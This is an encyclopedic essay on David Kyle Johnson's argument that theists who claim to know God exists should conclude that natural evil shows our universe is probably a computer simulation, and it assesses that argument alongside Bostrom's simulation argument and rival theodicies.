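# David Kyle Johnson on natural evil and the simulation hypothesis

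## Johnson's article and the two debates it joins

*Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2011) is an article in the philosophy of religion by David Kyle Johnson, who teaches at King's College in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania. It addresses an old difficulty for belief in God, which is to explain why a perfectly good and all-powerful creator would make a world with earthquakes and plagues. Johnson concludes that many theists, meaning people who believe in such a God, ought to think that God did not design our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation.

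Johnson's conclusion is conditional. He is writing about theists who cannot explain why God allows natural disasters but say they do not have to, because they already have enough reason to believe that God exists. He argues that if these theists know that God exists, as they claim, they should think that we live in a simulation.

Johnson restated the case in a series of blog posts, and in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III* (2012) he discusses the source of theists' supposed knowledge. Some theists cite arguments for God's existence, such as the claim that the universe needs a first cause. More often, he says, they appeal to direct experience of God, as the philosopher Alvin Plantinga does when he writes of a *sensus divinitatis*, an inner sense that makes believers aware of God. Johnson finds the arguments full of fallacies, and against the appeal to experience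 he points out that we distrust even our eyes when the evidence is against them. But he sets these objections aside and uses an analogy to explain why the knowledge would help if theists had it.

Suppose there is overwhelming evidence that Johnson's neighbor Caleb murdered an infant, but Johnson has a psychic link to Caleb's mind that guarantees knowledge, and has seen that Caleb is sane and incapable of any heinous act. Johnson can then go on believing in Caleb's innocence without explaining away any of the evidence, because he knows that some explanation exists, even if he never finds it. This is a real concession to theists, since it would make their belief rational despite disasters they cannot account for. But if Caleb is innocent, someone else murdered the infant.

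Johnson first argues that, given what these theists believe about God and about natural disasters, it follows logically that God cannot have designed our universe. He then makes a judgment of probability, arguing that a simulation is the likeliest way for someone other than God to have designed it. He clarified this difference in reply to a reader. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I* (2012), he had written that many theists are "logically forced" to conclude that we live in a simulation. The reader objected that theists have other possibilities to fall back on, and that Johnson's working figure of a 20% chance that we live in a simulation leaves an 80% chance that we do not. Johnson answered that he should have written "rationally forced", since a theist could choose a less likely designer without contradicting herself, but would be unreasonable to do so.

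A theist can deny that God designed our universe if the universe is a simulation. A simulation has to run on a computer, and the first such computer must be in an unsimulated world, called *base reality*. The theist can say that God made base reality, and that the *simulators*, who designed and run our simulation, are God's creatures and chose the laws that give us earthquakes. The simulators would not be gods themselves. When another reader suggested that whoever runs our simulation would have all the characteristics of a deity, Johnson replied that a programmer need not be all-good, all-knowing or all-powerful, and might by now have died without shutting the program down.

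Johnson aims to show that theists are committed to the simulation hypothesis if they know what they claim to know. He does not defend the hypothesis as true. He said so under his first post, and added that atheists "are not committed to it at all". Nor does he offer the simulators as his own way of excusing God, and in the article's abstract he calls the position "very unpalatable". But his argument is a conditional, so readers can use it in either direction. Those who find the simulation hypothesis absurd will conclude that theists do not know what they say they know, while those who find it credible can accept it and remain theists. Other philosophers have since defended the idea in this second way.

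### Natural evil and the free will theodicy

Philosophers of religion sort evil by its source. *Moral evil* is suffering that free agents cause by doing wrong, as in murder or torture. *Natural evil* is suffering that comes from natural processes, such as earthquakes and disease, and not from anyone's wrongdoing. A *theodicy* is an account of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow evil. The *free will theodicy*, probably the best known, holds that God allows moral evil because creatures' freedom is valuable enough to justify doing so.

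The University of Liverpool's *If our reality is a video game* (2020) puts this last view in everyday words. For theists, humans are special because God has given them the ability to choose between acting well and badly, and God generally does not interfere with their choices or the consequences. If someone commits murder or genocide, that person is to blame, not God. Many people reject this view even for moral evil. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part II* (2012), Johnson remarks that Hitler's freedom to choose to exterminate the Jews "just isn't that important".

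Even if the free will theodicy accounts for murder, it does not account for earthquakes. A fault slips because energy has built up where two plates press together. Nobody chose that, and it is hard to see whose freedom would have suffered if the plates had stayed still. The only agent who seems responsible is the one who set up the laws of nature, and for most theists that is God.

In *Natural Evil*, the philosopher Barry Dainton makes the difficulty more precise with the example of cancer, which is common in many animals but rare in elephants. Part of the reason seems to be that elephants have twenty copies of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumors, while humans have one. Dainton asks whether an all-powerful God was unable to give humans the same protection. An appeal to free will looks hopeless here, since a child with nineteen more copies of a gene would be no less free. Dainton also recalls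 a seven-year-old Japanese girl who survived the 2011 Tohoku tsunami and asked Pope Benedict XVI why disasters bring such suffering on children. Benedict replied that he asked himself the same question.

Some theists have long extended the free will theodicy to natural disasters by blaming them on a free agent, usually a demon. The Gnostics, religious movements of the early Christian centuries, blamed an imperfect lesser god. Johnson points out that if a demon causes an earthquake, the suffering that follows is moral evil, because a free agent did wrong in causing it. This is true even if the earthquake looks like any other to its victims. So a theist who blames demons is claiming that there is no natural evil, only moral evil mistaken for it, and has not shown how God and natural evil can exist together.

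Johnson allows that blaming such culprits protected belief in God well enough for centuries. Then scientists traced earthquakes to tectonic plates and diseases to germs and genetic faults, all governed by regular laws, and demons were no longer needed to explain them. In his view, this leaves a conflict among God's existence, God's authorship of the laws of nature, and the fact that disasters follow from those laws.

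Simulators would be a new kind of culprit. They would not need to push on the tectonic plates, because they wrote the laws that govern how the plates move. A geologist inside the simulation could describe those laws correctly without suspecting that anyone wrote them. If the simulators did wrong by writing such laws, the resulting suffering is moral evil, and a theist can respond to it as she responds to murder.

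### The simulation hypothesis and Bostrom's three alternatives

The *simulation hypothesis* is the claim that we are simulated minds living in a computer simulation. The computer would produce us as well as our surroundings. This is stranger than the familiar film plot in which a flesh-and-blood person lies in a tank with a cable in her neck, because we would have no bodies outside the simulation.

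Johnson's first post briefly explains how that could be so. Mental activity results from brain activity, and many people suspect that what matters in a brain is how its neurons connect and fire. If so, chips that connected and fired in the same way would produce a mind like ours. We could then think of a mind as a program that runs on a brain but could run on something else, though Johnson admits that this is a bit simplistic. Programmers could write a new mind, and if they fed it the kind of signals our senses send us, it would see objects, feel emotions and take the virtual things around it for physical ones. Enough such minds in one shared environment would make a simulated world. Johnson suggests several groups who might want one, including historians who would like to know how the Second World War would have gone if Hitler had known about the D-Day invasion.

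All of this assumes that a computer could sustain a conscious mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), whose article "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" started the modern debate, calls this assumption *substrate-independence*, the view that a mind depends on the right structure and processes, which could exist in silicon as well as in living tissue. He acknowledges that he borrows it from the philosophy of mind as a starting point for his argument. John Searle, the best-known dissenter, held that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to rules, and that no amount of this produces understanding.

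If Searle was right, there could be no simulated people of the kind Johnson describes. Johnson treats this as one more reason why nobody may ever make a simulated world, so he thinks it makes the simulation hypothesis less probable but does not rule it out. The reader who had objected to "logically forced" also suggested that consciousness might need a whole body and its surroundings, not just a brain. Johnson disagreed, but added that it would matter little, since the computer could simulate those too. That seems right, though it would not satisfy Searle, who objected to computation itself, however much of a person the programmers include.

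Bostrom's article contains what is now known as the *simulation argument*, and people regularly confuse it with the simulation hypothesis. He argues that at least one of the following claims is true:

- The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with technology far beyond ours.
- A civilization that does reach this stage will almost certainly not run many simulations of its own evolutionary past, or of alternative versions of it.
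- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The simulations in question are *ancestor simulations*, in which an advanced civilization simulates people like its own forebears. To see how the three claims are connected, suppose that civilizations like ours often reach the posthuman stage and that a fair number of them run ancestor simulations. Bostrom argues that their computers could run a vast number of these. Most people with experiences like ours would then be simulated, and since a simulated life feels the same from the inside, we could not tell that we were among the exceptions. If there were a thousand simulated populations for every original one of the same size, we should put the odds that we are simulated at a thousand to one. If minds can run on computers at all, we can avoid this result only by supposing that civilizations rarely reach the posthuman stage or that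 those that do rarely run ancestor simulations.

Bostrom argues for the three-way choice, not that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument*, on his website, he discusses a critic, Brian Weatherson, who is willing to accept that simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones but rejects the inference that we are probably simulated ourselves. Bostrom doesn't accept even the first claim, because he thinks we lack grounds for ruling out any of the three alternatives. He claims to have shown only that nobody can consistently expect our descendants to run large numbers of ancestor simulations and also be confident that we are not living in one.

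Johnson adopts this part. He reasons that if our descendants will run ancestor simulations, we are almost certainly in one, so we should be about as confident that we are simulated as we are that they will run them. To get a number, he has to add a way of dividing the odds among the possible futures, because the three-way choice does not supply one. But he only needs the simulation hypothesis to be more likely than the other hypotheses in which someone besides God designed our universe, which it can be even if it is improbable.

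### How the idea came into print

Others had brought simulators into the problem of evil before Johnson. Dainton suggested the idea briefly in a 2002 paper, "Innocence Lost", which covers many other topics, including skepticism and the ethics of running simulations. Bostrom's argument was already circulating by then, and Dainton mainly sought to broaden it by arguing that we might well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious. In "Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument" (2010), Eric Steinhart used Bostrom's reasoning to build new versions of the cosmological and design arguments for a creator, and he also discussed theodicy. He found the simulation argument more favorable to Neoplatonism, the ancient philosophy in which all things flow from a single source, than to theism.

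Johnson's article appeared in *Philo*, volume 14, number 2, pages 161 to 175. It seems to have been the first peer-reviewed discussion of what Dainton later named the *simulation solution*, the theodicy that attributes apparent natural evil to the free choices of simulators. The issue is dated Fall/Winter 2011 but may have come out late, because in April 2012 Johnson told readers that the paper "will appear" in the journal's latest volume.

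By then Johnson was presenting the case to a wider public. Three of his four posts appeared on April 9, 11 and 14 on Rationally Speaking, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's blog. A podcast episode followed on April 25, which Pigliucci and his co-host had recorded live with Johnson at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism. The description of the episode, Rationally Speaking's *Live at NECSS* (2012), already confuses Bostrom's three-way choice with an estimate of how likely one of the options is. It introduces the simulation argument as the case that it is "roughly 20% likely" that we live in a simulation.

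The simulation solution then gained sincere defenders. Dainton returned to it in 2018 with a full-length defense. Bostrom's website now lists that paper and a later one on the same side, but not Johnson's article. By 2025 the solution was familiar enough to draw criticism. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups simulations with backwards causation and pre-existent human souls as "extravagant metaphysical speculations" that theists have resorted to in order to blame someone for natural evil. It makes the simpler proposal that a free will theodicy for earthquakes and disease needs no hidden author of the laws of nature, so long as free creatures could have prevented the suffering and did not.

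## The logical argument: God, the laws of nature and natural disasters

Philosophers call the charge that God and evil cannot exist together the *logical problem of evil*. Most theist philosophers Johnson knows think that Alvin Plantinga has solved it. To show that God's existence is consistent with natural evil, Plantinga only has to describe a possible situation in which both exist. He need not believe that the situation is real. In his story, demons freely cause earthquakes and hurricanes, and God does not prevent free agents from doing evil.

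Besides objecting that evil done by demons is moral evil, Johnson thinks that Plantinga is working on the wrong problem. In his second post, Johnson restates it as a conflict among three propositions that modern academic theists accept:

- A perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God exists.
- God created and designed the physical universe, including its laws.
- Natural disasters, and the evil they cause, are a direct byproduct of those laws.

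If demons cause earthquakes, the laws of nature do not, and the last proposition is false. So even if Plantinga's story is possible, it cannot show that all three propositions are consistent. Johnson told a reader that, as far as he knew, nobody else had put the problem this way.

A theist could reject the last proposition. The televangelist Pat Robertson did so when he blamed the Haitian earthquake on a pact with the devil, but Johnson thinks no theist who respects science can do the same. One reader suggested that God controls the weather only when necessary. Johnson answered that we would then see weather that defies physics, such as hurricanes forming over land. Another reader proposed a subtler demon that nudges a single atom, creating a disturbance that grows into a tornado under the laws of physics. But the same reader pointed out that the equations of fluid dynamics already allow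 for tornadoes without a demon.

To show why it matters who wrote the laws of nature, Johnson imagines designing a house for his Yorkie, Alex, and making him live there. The walls contain puppy-killing machines that reach out at random with picks and saws. Even if Alex were lucky enough never to get hurt, Johnson would not be a loving master. Johnson (2022) repeats the analogy in *Does God Exist?* and concludes that a God who wrote our laws of nature would not be even "minimally decent".

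Johnson's argument depends heavily on the analogy, because the three propositions do not contradict one another on their own. He has to add that a perfectly good and all-powerful being would never design laws that produce such disasters. We readily agree about the house because the owner could have left the machines out and we can think of nothing that would justify them. Theists who reply to Johnson usually argue either that God could not have left such disasters out or that we can think of something that would justify them.

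### Better laws and good reasons

Some theists say that God could not have made a universe without natural disasters, because no other kind of universe was possible. Johnson replies that an all-powerful being can do anything logically possible, and that the laws of physics limit only what is physically possible. He adds that most theists believe in a world without natural disasters, heaven, and that even those who don't believe in heaven accept that it is logically possible. Dainton's example of elephants, which have extra copies of a tumor-suppressing gene, suggests that God could have spared us some suffering without changing the laws of physics.

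The best reply is that heaven may be a poor comparison, because it shows that a world without disasters is possible, but perhaps not that life could evolve by itself under regular laws in such a world. Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson (2025) give a reason to take this reply seriously in *The Omission Theodicy*. When food is plentiful, animals multiply until they are hungry again, and this doesn't depend on the strength of the weak nuclear force or any other detail of physics. Cutter and Swenson conclude that almost any Darwinian process will lead to scarcity unless someone intelligent and benevolent manages it.

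If they are right, God could not have prevented starvation among animals just by choosing better physical constants. But this does not explain earthquakes, or why God did not manage the process himself.

In a comment on Johnson's third post, a reader mentioned theists who say that the world had no disasters until Adam and Eve sinned. Johnson asked how eating fruit could change the laws of physics and compared the punishment to "the death penalty for jaywalking". The story also would not easily explain why animals suffered before humans existed.

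Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, argues instead that God has a good reason for natural evil, because it gives people opportunities for compassion, generosity and courage. Johnson objects that God could have provided these opportunities in less evil ways, and that they are not worth the suffering. He says that no member of Doctors Without Borders has ever been thankful for a disaster, and that we would lock up a Bond villain who caused earthquakes with a giant laser to improve our characters.

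Swinburne's defenders can reply to both examples. A doctor can wish that a particular earthquake had never happened without wishing for a world in which nobody needs help. And the villain has no rights over the people he harms, but God, who gave them their lives, might have some right to let them suffer for a good purpose, as parents sometimes do with their children.

Even so, Swinburne's reason looks too weak for the worst cases. Vitale (2011), in *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God*, distinguishes horrors that someone causes or permits to avert a greater harm from those that serve a "pure benefit", which averts nothing worse. We accept that a surgeon may amputate a leg to save a life, but hardly anyone would accept an amputation meant to teach the patient's family patience. Opportunities for courage seem closer to this second case. Suffering also falls on people who have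 no chance to become braver through it, such as an infant who drowns in a tsunami. Cutter and Swenson remark that the world is not like a well-designed video game, with challenges suited to each player's needs.

Whether courage is worth a tsunami presumably does not vary from one possible world to another. If Johnson is right that it is not, then no possible God could have had this reason, and Swinburne cannot use it even to show that the three propositions are consistent. But it is hard to be sure that no other reason would do.

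Skeptical theists press this difficulty. They say that we should not expect to know God's reasons for permitting evil, and they propose none themselves. The Thinking to Believe blog post *Tied at the Hip* (2012) argues that our knowledge is too limited and our view of time too short for us to tell whether God could have a sufficient reason for permitting a given amount of evil, and that it would therefore be premature to call such a reason highly improbable.

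Johnson replies that evil lowers the probability of God's existence even if God may have hidden reasons for allowing it, "no matter how you plug the probabilities into Bayes' theorem". He developed this objection in a 2013 article, "A Refutation of Skeptical Theism", and defended it in 2017 against a critic, Perrine. But Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives this result only if evil is less likely with God than without. Someone who starts out 50% confident that God exists should drop to 10% if she thinks suffering like ours had a 10% chance of occurring with God and a 90% chance without. If she thinks the two chances are equal, she should stay at 50%. Skeptical theists can answer that we don't know enough about God's reasons to compare the chances.

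Johnson also worries about our moral knowledge. If we cannot be sure that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was bad, because God may have had a reason to allow it, he thinks we cannot be sure that the Holocaust was bad either. This seems to confuse whether an event is bad with whether allowing it is wrong. Losing a leg is bad for a patient even when the surgeon is right to amputate. Similarly, a theist can be certain that the tsunami was terrible while being unsure whether God was wrong to allow it. The theist still has the harder task of explaining why we should try to prevent disasters if they may serve some hidden good.

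Johnson's last objection is that if theists may say that God knows some way to reconcile the three propositions, then anyone can answer any charge of contradiction by appealing to a solution beyond our grasp. This would be a good objection if the meanings of the words alone made the propositions contradictory, as with the statement that there is a square circle, which Johnson uses elsewhere as an example of something even God cannot make true. A hidden reason could not resolve that kind of contradiction. But here the contradiction depends on the added claim that no good being would design such laws, and a skeptical theist can doubt that claim without doubting logic.

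### Negligent angels

Cutter and Swenson won the 2025 Sanders Prize, according to the Marc Sanders Foundation's *Philosophy of Religion* page, for an answer that Johnson's 2012 posts do not consider. They propose that free creatures could have prevented apparent natural evil and were to blame for not doing so. In one version, God assigned a group of angels to look after the earth, but they abandoned the job. They were supposed to steer evolution away from parasites and mass starvation, and to protect animals from accidents, for example by giving a fawn the urge to flee before a forest fire began.

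In another version, the culprits are aliens who feel little pain themselves. They realize that life on other planets will probably suffer terribly, and some of them draw up an expensive plan to prevent it. The others find objections, often out of self-interest, and the aliens do nothing.

These angels and aliens don't cause earthquakes, so scientists have nothing to revise. Disasters result from the laws of nature, which God designed. God is still perfectly good if he had good reason to leave prevention to others, and Cutter and Swenson suggest that he wanted creatures to have real responsibility for how things turn out. On the face of it, then, all three of Johnson's propositions are true in this story. The story also fits how suffering is distributed. A malicious government would harm its opponents, but under a negligent one people suffer haphazardly, depending on where they live when disaster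 strikes or which genes they have.

Johnson could object that this still makes God the source of the disasters. Someone who built the killing machines and hired a sitter to keep Alex away from them could hardly put all the blame on the sitter for leaving. Cutter and Swenson picture creation differently, using Lego as an analogy. A father might build a model for his child and hand her a hammer, or he might give her the pieces and let her decide whether to build anything. They think God did something like the latter.

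Whether this helps depends on whether the laws behind natural disasters are more like Lego pieces or like machines in the walls. If any evolving world tends toward hunger, it is reasonable to treat that tendency as part of the raw material. Cutter and Swenson give no similar argument for earthquakes. They also assume that a free will theodicy works for moral evil, which Johnson denies. Still, they offer theists who share that assumption a way to accept all three propositions, though it requires believing in negligent angels or aliens.

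### From knowing God to denying his design

Johnson addresses his own argument to theists who have no such answer but say they know that God exists. In his third post, he discusses the case of Caleb, the neighbor whom a psychic link shows to be incapable of a heinous act, and concludes only that some explanation must exist. On the Rationally Speaking podcast, he goes further and argues that either the act was not heinous or someone else did it. Murdering an infant is plainly heinous, so he concludes that someone else did it.

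Johnson applies the same reasoning to God. The theist knows that a perfectly good God exists, and scientists have shown that disasters follow from the laws of nature. If a perfectly good God would not design laws that cause such evil, then either the disasters are not evil or God did not design our universe. He thinks the second is easier to accept. He needs a separate argument to show that simulators are the most likely designers.

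The parallel is not exact, because "heinous" describes what a person does, while the evil of a disaster lies in what happens to its victims. An infant's death is terrible even if whoever caused it did nothing wrong. So saying that Caleb's act was not heinous corresponds to saying that God did no wrong in designing the laws. A theist can say this about God and still believe that the tsunami was a great evil. To exclude this option, Johnson has to rely on the puppy house example and his rejection of hidden reasons.

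But Johnson allows for unknown explanations. He says that he need not explain away the evidence against Caleb, and that someone who already knows God exists can likewise know there is an explanation for the evidence against God, "even if I can't come up with one". The theist can answer that she knows God is good, so she knows he had a good reason for the laws of nature, even if she cannot say what it was. Skeptical theists usually claim only that there may be such a reason. If her knowledge were as secure as Johnson's psychic link, evil would not lower her confidence either, because Bayes' theorem leaves a probability of 100% unchanged.

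The theist also would not have to worry that skeptical theism weakens her grounds for believing in God. Ostrowick (2017) argues that it undermines the cosmological argument, which requires us to know God's intentions. That is a serious problem for someone who relies on the argument, but Johnson grants that the theist knows God exists, however she came to know it.

Johnson could reply that the two unknown explanations are very different. The facts he is missing about Caleb are ordinary ones, such as who else was in the house. He does not have to suppose that murdering an infant might be acceptable for some reason beyond his understanding. The theist who keeps God as designer has to suppose something like this about earthquakes, and Johnson understandably finds that harder to believe than that there was another designer. But a theist can lack a solution without agreeing that none exists. Johnson's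 argument against her assumes that no hidden reason could be good enough, which she denies.

### Does the theist also know that God is the creator?

Johnson grants knowledge of God's existence, goodness, knowledge and power, but not knowledge that God designed our universe, which many theists would say they also have. *Who designed the designer?*, an article on the design argument, notes that classical theism takes God to be both creator and designer of the world. It adds that people more often assume than argue that the first cause and the designer are the same being. How the theist came to know of God matters to Johnson's argument.

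A theist who relies on the claim that the universe needs a first cause can give up God's design of our laws fairly easily. The apologetics site Thinking Matters argues that the cosmological argument works as long as a single finite, contingent thing exists (one that might not have existed), and that a simulated universe would qualify. The site offers this in defense of theism, but it also helps Johnson's case, because God could be the first cause of base reality while someone else designed our laws.

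A theist who infers God's existence from the order in nature cannot deny that God designed that order without losing her reason for believing in God. Whether a theist who appeals to direct experience can deny it depends on what she experiences. One of Plantinga's examples is the belief that God created this vast universe, which may come to someone looking at the night sky. If such beliefs count as knowledge, then what Johnson grants includes the proposition he wants the theist to give up.

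In Caleb's case, this would be like learning through the psychic link that Caleb caused the infant's death and that he is incapable of a heinous act. Johnson would then have no reason to look for another culprit and would have to conclude that the act was not heinous, however it looked. He could object that nobody can know three inconsistent propositions, but the theist can reason from her knowledge that all three are true to the conclusion that they are consistent.

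In a note to *Does God Exist?*, Johnson himself rejects the idea that demons wrote the laws of nature, partly because theists believe that God created those laws. Yet he goes on to call a simulation the theist's only way to avoid atheism, even though the same belief would seem to rule out simulators too.

The theist might say that God created our universe indirectly, by creating the world in which the simulators live. Cutter and Swenson think this severely weakens the doctrine of creation, especially since the simulators might be simulated too, leaving us many levels away from anything God made directly. This matters little to a theist who takes "creator" to mean the ultimate source of everything, but someone who believes that God made the earth and saw that it was good would have to give up a central part of her faith.

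## The argument from probability: why a simulation and not another designer

A theist who accepts that God did not design our universe still has to decide where it came from. Johnson answers that it is "most likely, a computer simulation". To support this, he estimates how probable the simulation hypothesis is for anyone, theist or not, and then claims that the other explanations involving a designer besides God are less probable.

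### Where the 20% comes from

In his first post, Johnson lists five possibilities for our future. We might build a simulated world, or technical limits, ethical objections, loss of interest or extinction might prevent it. He thinks we know too little to call any of these likelier than the others, so he gives each 20%. He ties our confidence that we are simulated to our confidence that we will build such worlds, so he also puts the chance that we live in a simulation at 20%.

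This reasoning gives only a minimum for the chance that we are simulated. If building simulations would make it almost certain that we are simulated, that chance must be at least about as high as the chance that we will build them. It could be higher, because simulated people might die out, or their simulators might switch off the computer, before those people built any simulations of their own.

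Johnson credits the 20% to Bostrom, whose original article contains neither the number nor the five futures. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) suggests dividing our confidence "roughly evenly" among three alternatives, which would give the simulation hypothesis about a third. The 20% appears in Tierney's New York Times column *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy’s Couch* (2007), where Bostrom offers it as a "gut feeling, and it's nothing more than that". Johnson therefore seems to have added a derivation to a number that Bostrom gave without one.

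Other people's hunches are very different. Tierney thought the odds might be better than even. The philosopher David Chalmers says "at least 25 percent or so", while Eric Schwitzgebel, who quotes him, puts the probability between 0.1% and 1%.

One of Johnson's blog readers objected that his answer depends on how he divides up the possibilities. The reader suggested replacing "we blow ourselves up" with "we blow up all but 10 people", "all but 11 people" and so on. More realistically, we could split extinction into war, disease and asteroid impact. That would give seven possibilities instead of five, and the chance that we build a simulated world would fall from 1/5 to 1/7, or about 14%, although we had learned nothing. We could also combine all the ways of failing into one possibility, which would raise the chance to 50%.

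Johnson replied that the reader's extra cases all fall under extinction, and that his five possibilities seem to cover everything. He added that he meant *epistemic probability*, or how confident we should be given what we know. Under its rules, he said, we should treat options as equally likely when we know nothing that favors one over another.

This doesn't answer the objection, because the list of seven covers everything too. Johnson needs a reason to apply the rule to his list and not to another. His treatment of doubts about computer consciousness illustrates the problem. He counts them as one more obstacle and says that this lowers the probability "from 20% to 16%", which is roughly what we get by dividing 100% by six instead of five. On this method, the doubts lower the probability by about four percentage points however convincing we find Searle's arguments.

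Bostrom is careful to avoid this problem in the central step of his argument. He asks us to imagine that some percentage of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% carry it, and you have never had your DNA sequenced, you should be 30% confident that you carry it. Similarly, if we knew what fraction of people with experiences like ours were simulated, that fraction should be our confidence that we are simulated. Bostrom points out that this rule only concerns which person you are in a known population. It does not tell us to treat rival theories equally whenever we are ignorant, and he says that rules which do so run into paradoxes. Johnson needs a rule of that more ambitious kind for his five futures. (Bostrom's advice to divide our confidence roughly evenly doesn't follow from his cautious rule either, but his main conclusion does not depend on it.)

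### Likelier than what?

Johnson would still have an argument without the 20% figure, because he only needs a simulation to be more probable than the other scenarios in which God isn't the designer. He says we can "quibble with the numbers" and that 10% or 5% would do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before considering the problem of evil, a theist gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of 0.20 and all other origins without God as designer a combined probability of 0.05. If she then becomes certain that God did not design our universe, only these possibilities remain, and she should be 80% confident in the simulation hypothesis (0.20 out of 0.25). If she had started by giving it only 0.05, with the same 0.05 for its rivals, she would end up at 50%.

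Neither result is close to certainty, though Johnson promises in his first post to explain why a theist might have to conclude it is "100% likely" that we live in a simulation. The most likely hypothesis can even be improbable. If the simulation hypothesis had a weight of 0.05 and four rivals had 0.03 each, it would be more likely than any of them but still have a probability of only 29% (0.05 out of a total of 0.17). Johnson would then be right that a simulation is the best single guess, but it would be odd to say that the theist was committed to believing it.

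These figures also assume that she is certain God did not design our universe. If she is only 50% confident of that, because God may have had a hidden reason for our laws, the 80% becomes 40%. The 80% also falls if she takes seriously the proposal in *Omission Theodicy* that free creatures could have prevented natural evil but did not.

### The rival origins

One rival to the simulation hypothesis is that nobody designed our universe. When a reader suggested that the world might have arisen spontaneously through natural processes, Johnson answered that theists are logically forced to conclude that "someone else" created it. But his logical argument, if it works, shows only that God did not design our universe, not that someone else did. God might have made a process that produces universes whose laws are settled by chance.

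Johnson has a good reply, although he does not give it. A loving owner who would not build a house with puppy-killing machines in the walls also would not let a random process choose the plans and then move the puppy in. If God left the laws of nature to chance, he could not blame a free creature for them. So a theist who thinks God is too good to have designed the universe has a similar reason to doubt that God left it undesigned. An atheist has no such reason and can consider an undesigned universe far more likely than a simulation.

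A lesser god might also have created our world. *An Argument for Humean Creationism* takes up David Hume's suggestion that the creators of our world are probably imperfect beings much like ourselves. Simulators fit that description, so the competing hypothesis is that an imperfect creator made our universe without a computer. Johnson prefers simulators because we have some evidence for them. We already simulate things on computers, and our descendants may simulate people, whereas he sees no reason to think that he is dreaming or that an evil demon is deceiving him.

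This seems right for most of us, but Johnson is supposed to be reasoning from the theist's beliefs. She already believes in one bodiless mind that can make universes, so a weaker one may not seem exotic to her. She may also believe that minds require souls, in which case she will doubt that a computer could have a soul. Johnson doesn't account for either belief in his 20% figure.

A reader proposed another alternative, that our universe might be made of real matter inside "a giant cosmic petri dish". Johnson replied that he loved the idea, but he did not say why it was less likely than a simulation. The petri dish would also clear God of blame for natural evil, since creatures would have made our universe. A theist persuaded by the rest of Johnson's argument might do better to conclude that some creature made our world, and leave open whether it used a computer.

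### Demons and the Fall

Demons are more serious rivals if they shaped the laws of nature. Plantinga has more recently favored a version of his story in which demons disordered nature at a deep level while the world was forming, instead of pushing on faults, and plate tectonics has been dangerous ever since. A geologist could accept this without changing her account of earthquakes.

*Subsumption theodicies* treat natural evil as moral evil by blaming it on a creature. A later defense of the simulation solution, listed on Bostrom's website, holds that the solution avoids several difficulties facing traditional theodicies of this sort, two of which concern demons.

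The *precision problem* is that our laws of physics seem too finely adjusted to have come from a fight. By some estimates, a minute change in the strength of gravity would have prevented stars from forming or left no time for life to evolve. If angels wanted a world without suffering, demons wanted one much worse than ours, and neither side won, we would expect a disordered, lifeless universe. Two people wrestling over a radio with a dozen dials, each wanting a different station, would be unlikely to land on a third station by accident. If the demons had no opposition, it is hard to see why the world isn't worse. Simulators could have wanted a world like ours without caring much about the suffering in it.

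The *diabolical problem* is that many theists have religious reasons to reject the kind of demons needed to explain natural evil. In one Jewish tradition, Satan works for God as a sort of prosecutor. In the Quran, he falls because he refuses to bow to Adam, which is too late for him to have caused animal suffering before humans existed.

The other two difficulties concern the Fall. The *historical problem* is that animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before anyone could sin. Some theists reply that God created a young world that looks old, or that he foresaw human sin and added natural evil in advance. It is hard to see why God would create consistent evidence in fossils, genes and rocks for a history that never happened. And punishing sin in advance would be a poor way to teach humans, since people who learn about prehistoric suffering usually conclude that humans can't have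 caused it.

The *connection problem* is that nothing obvious links human sin to plate tectonics. If sin was bound to damage nature, we can ask why God made nature so fragile. If God changed nature as a punishment, we can ask why the punishment falls on infants and animals. The simulation hypothesis avoids this problem, because someone who writes dangerous laws of nature for a world full of people will obviously cause suffering.

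These arguments help Johnson less than they might seem to. In many versions of the Fall, God is still the designer, so the Fall's problems make the simulation solution the better theodicy but do not remove a rival designer from Johnson's comparison. The precision problem counts against a war among spirits, but not against a single indifferent spirit who wanted a universe with life in it. A Christian who already believes in fallen angels will not be persuaded by the diabolical problem, and probably finds simulators harder to believe in. To favor simulators over an indifferent spirit, Johnson needs independent evidence that they exist, which is why Bostrom's argument matters so much here.

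### How many people like us are simulated?

Bostrom's three alternatives come from a short formula. Let P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, I the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of them runs. If simulated populations are on average as large as original ones, then

simulated fraction = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

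The product P × I × N is the number of simulated populations for every original one, and the 1 stands for the original. Suppose that only 1% of civilizations mature, that only 1% of those run simulations, and that each of these runs a million. There are then 100 simulated populations for every original one, and 100/101, or about 99%, of people like us are simulated. (Bostrom's website also lists an article that reports a bug in the original argument and two ways to repair it while keeping the conclusion.)

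A million simulations is a modest number by Bostrom's estimates. He thinks simulating every human mind in history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations a second. One such computer could therefore run a million ancestor simulations in a second.

The reader who proposed the petri dish doubted that simulating our world could take so little computing power. Bostrom agrees that nobody could simulate the whole universe in full detail without new physics, but thinks the simulators could fill in details only when someone was about to look. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's brain or rewind the simulation a few seconds. The reader answered that a program able to predict what we will notice might need to be cleverer than we are, and running it could take as much computing power as the shortcut saved. Johnson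 admitted that he was simply more optimistic.

### Would ethics stop the simulators?

An advanced civilization might think it wrong to simulate people who suffer. In the example above, 1% of mature civilizations run simulations. If ethical objections stopped 99% of those, only one mature civilization in 10,000 would run them, and half of all people like us would still be simulated. To bring that share down to about 1%, all but one in a million mature civilizations would have to abstain. But if the exceptions ran their planet-sized computers for a day at Bostrom's rate, about 99.9% of people like us would be simulated.

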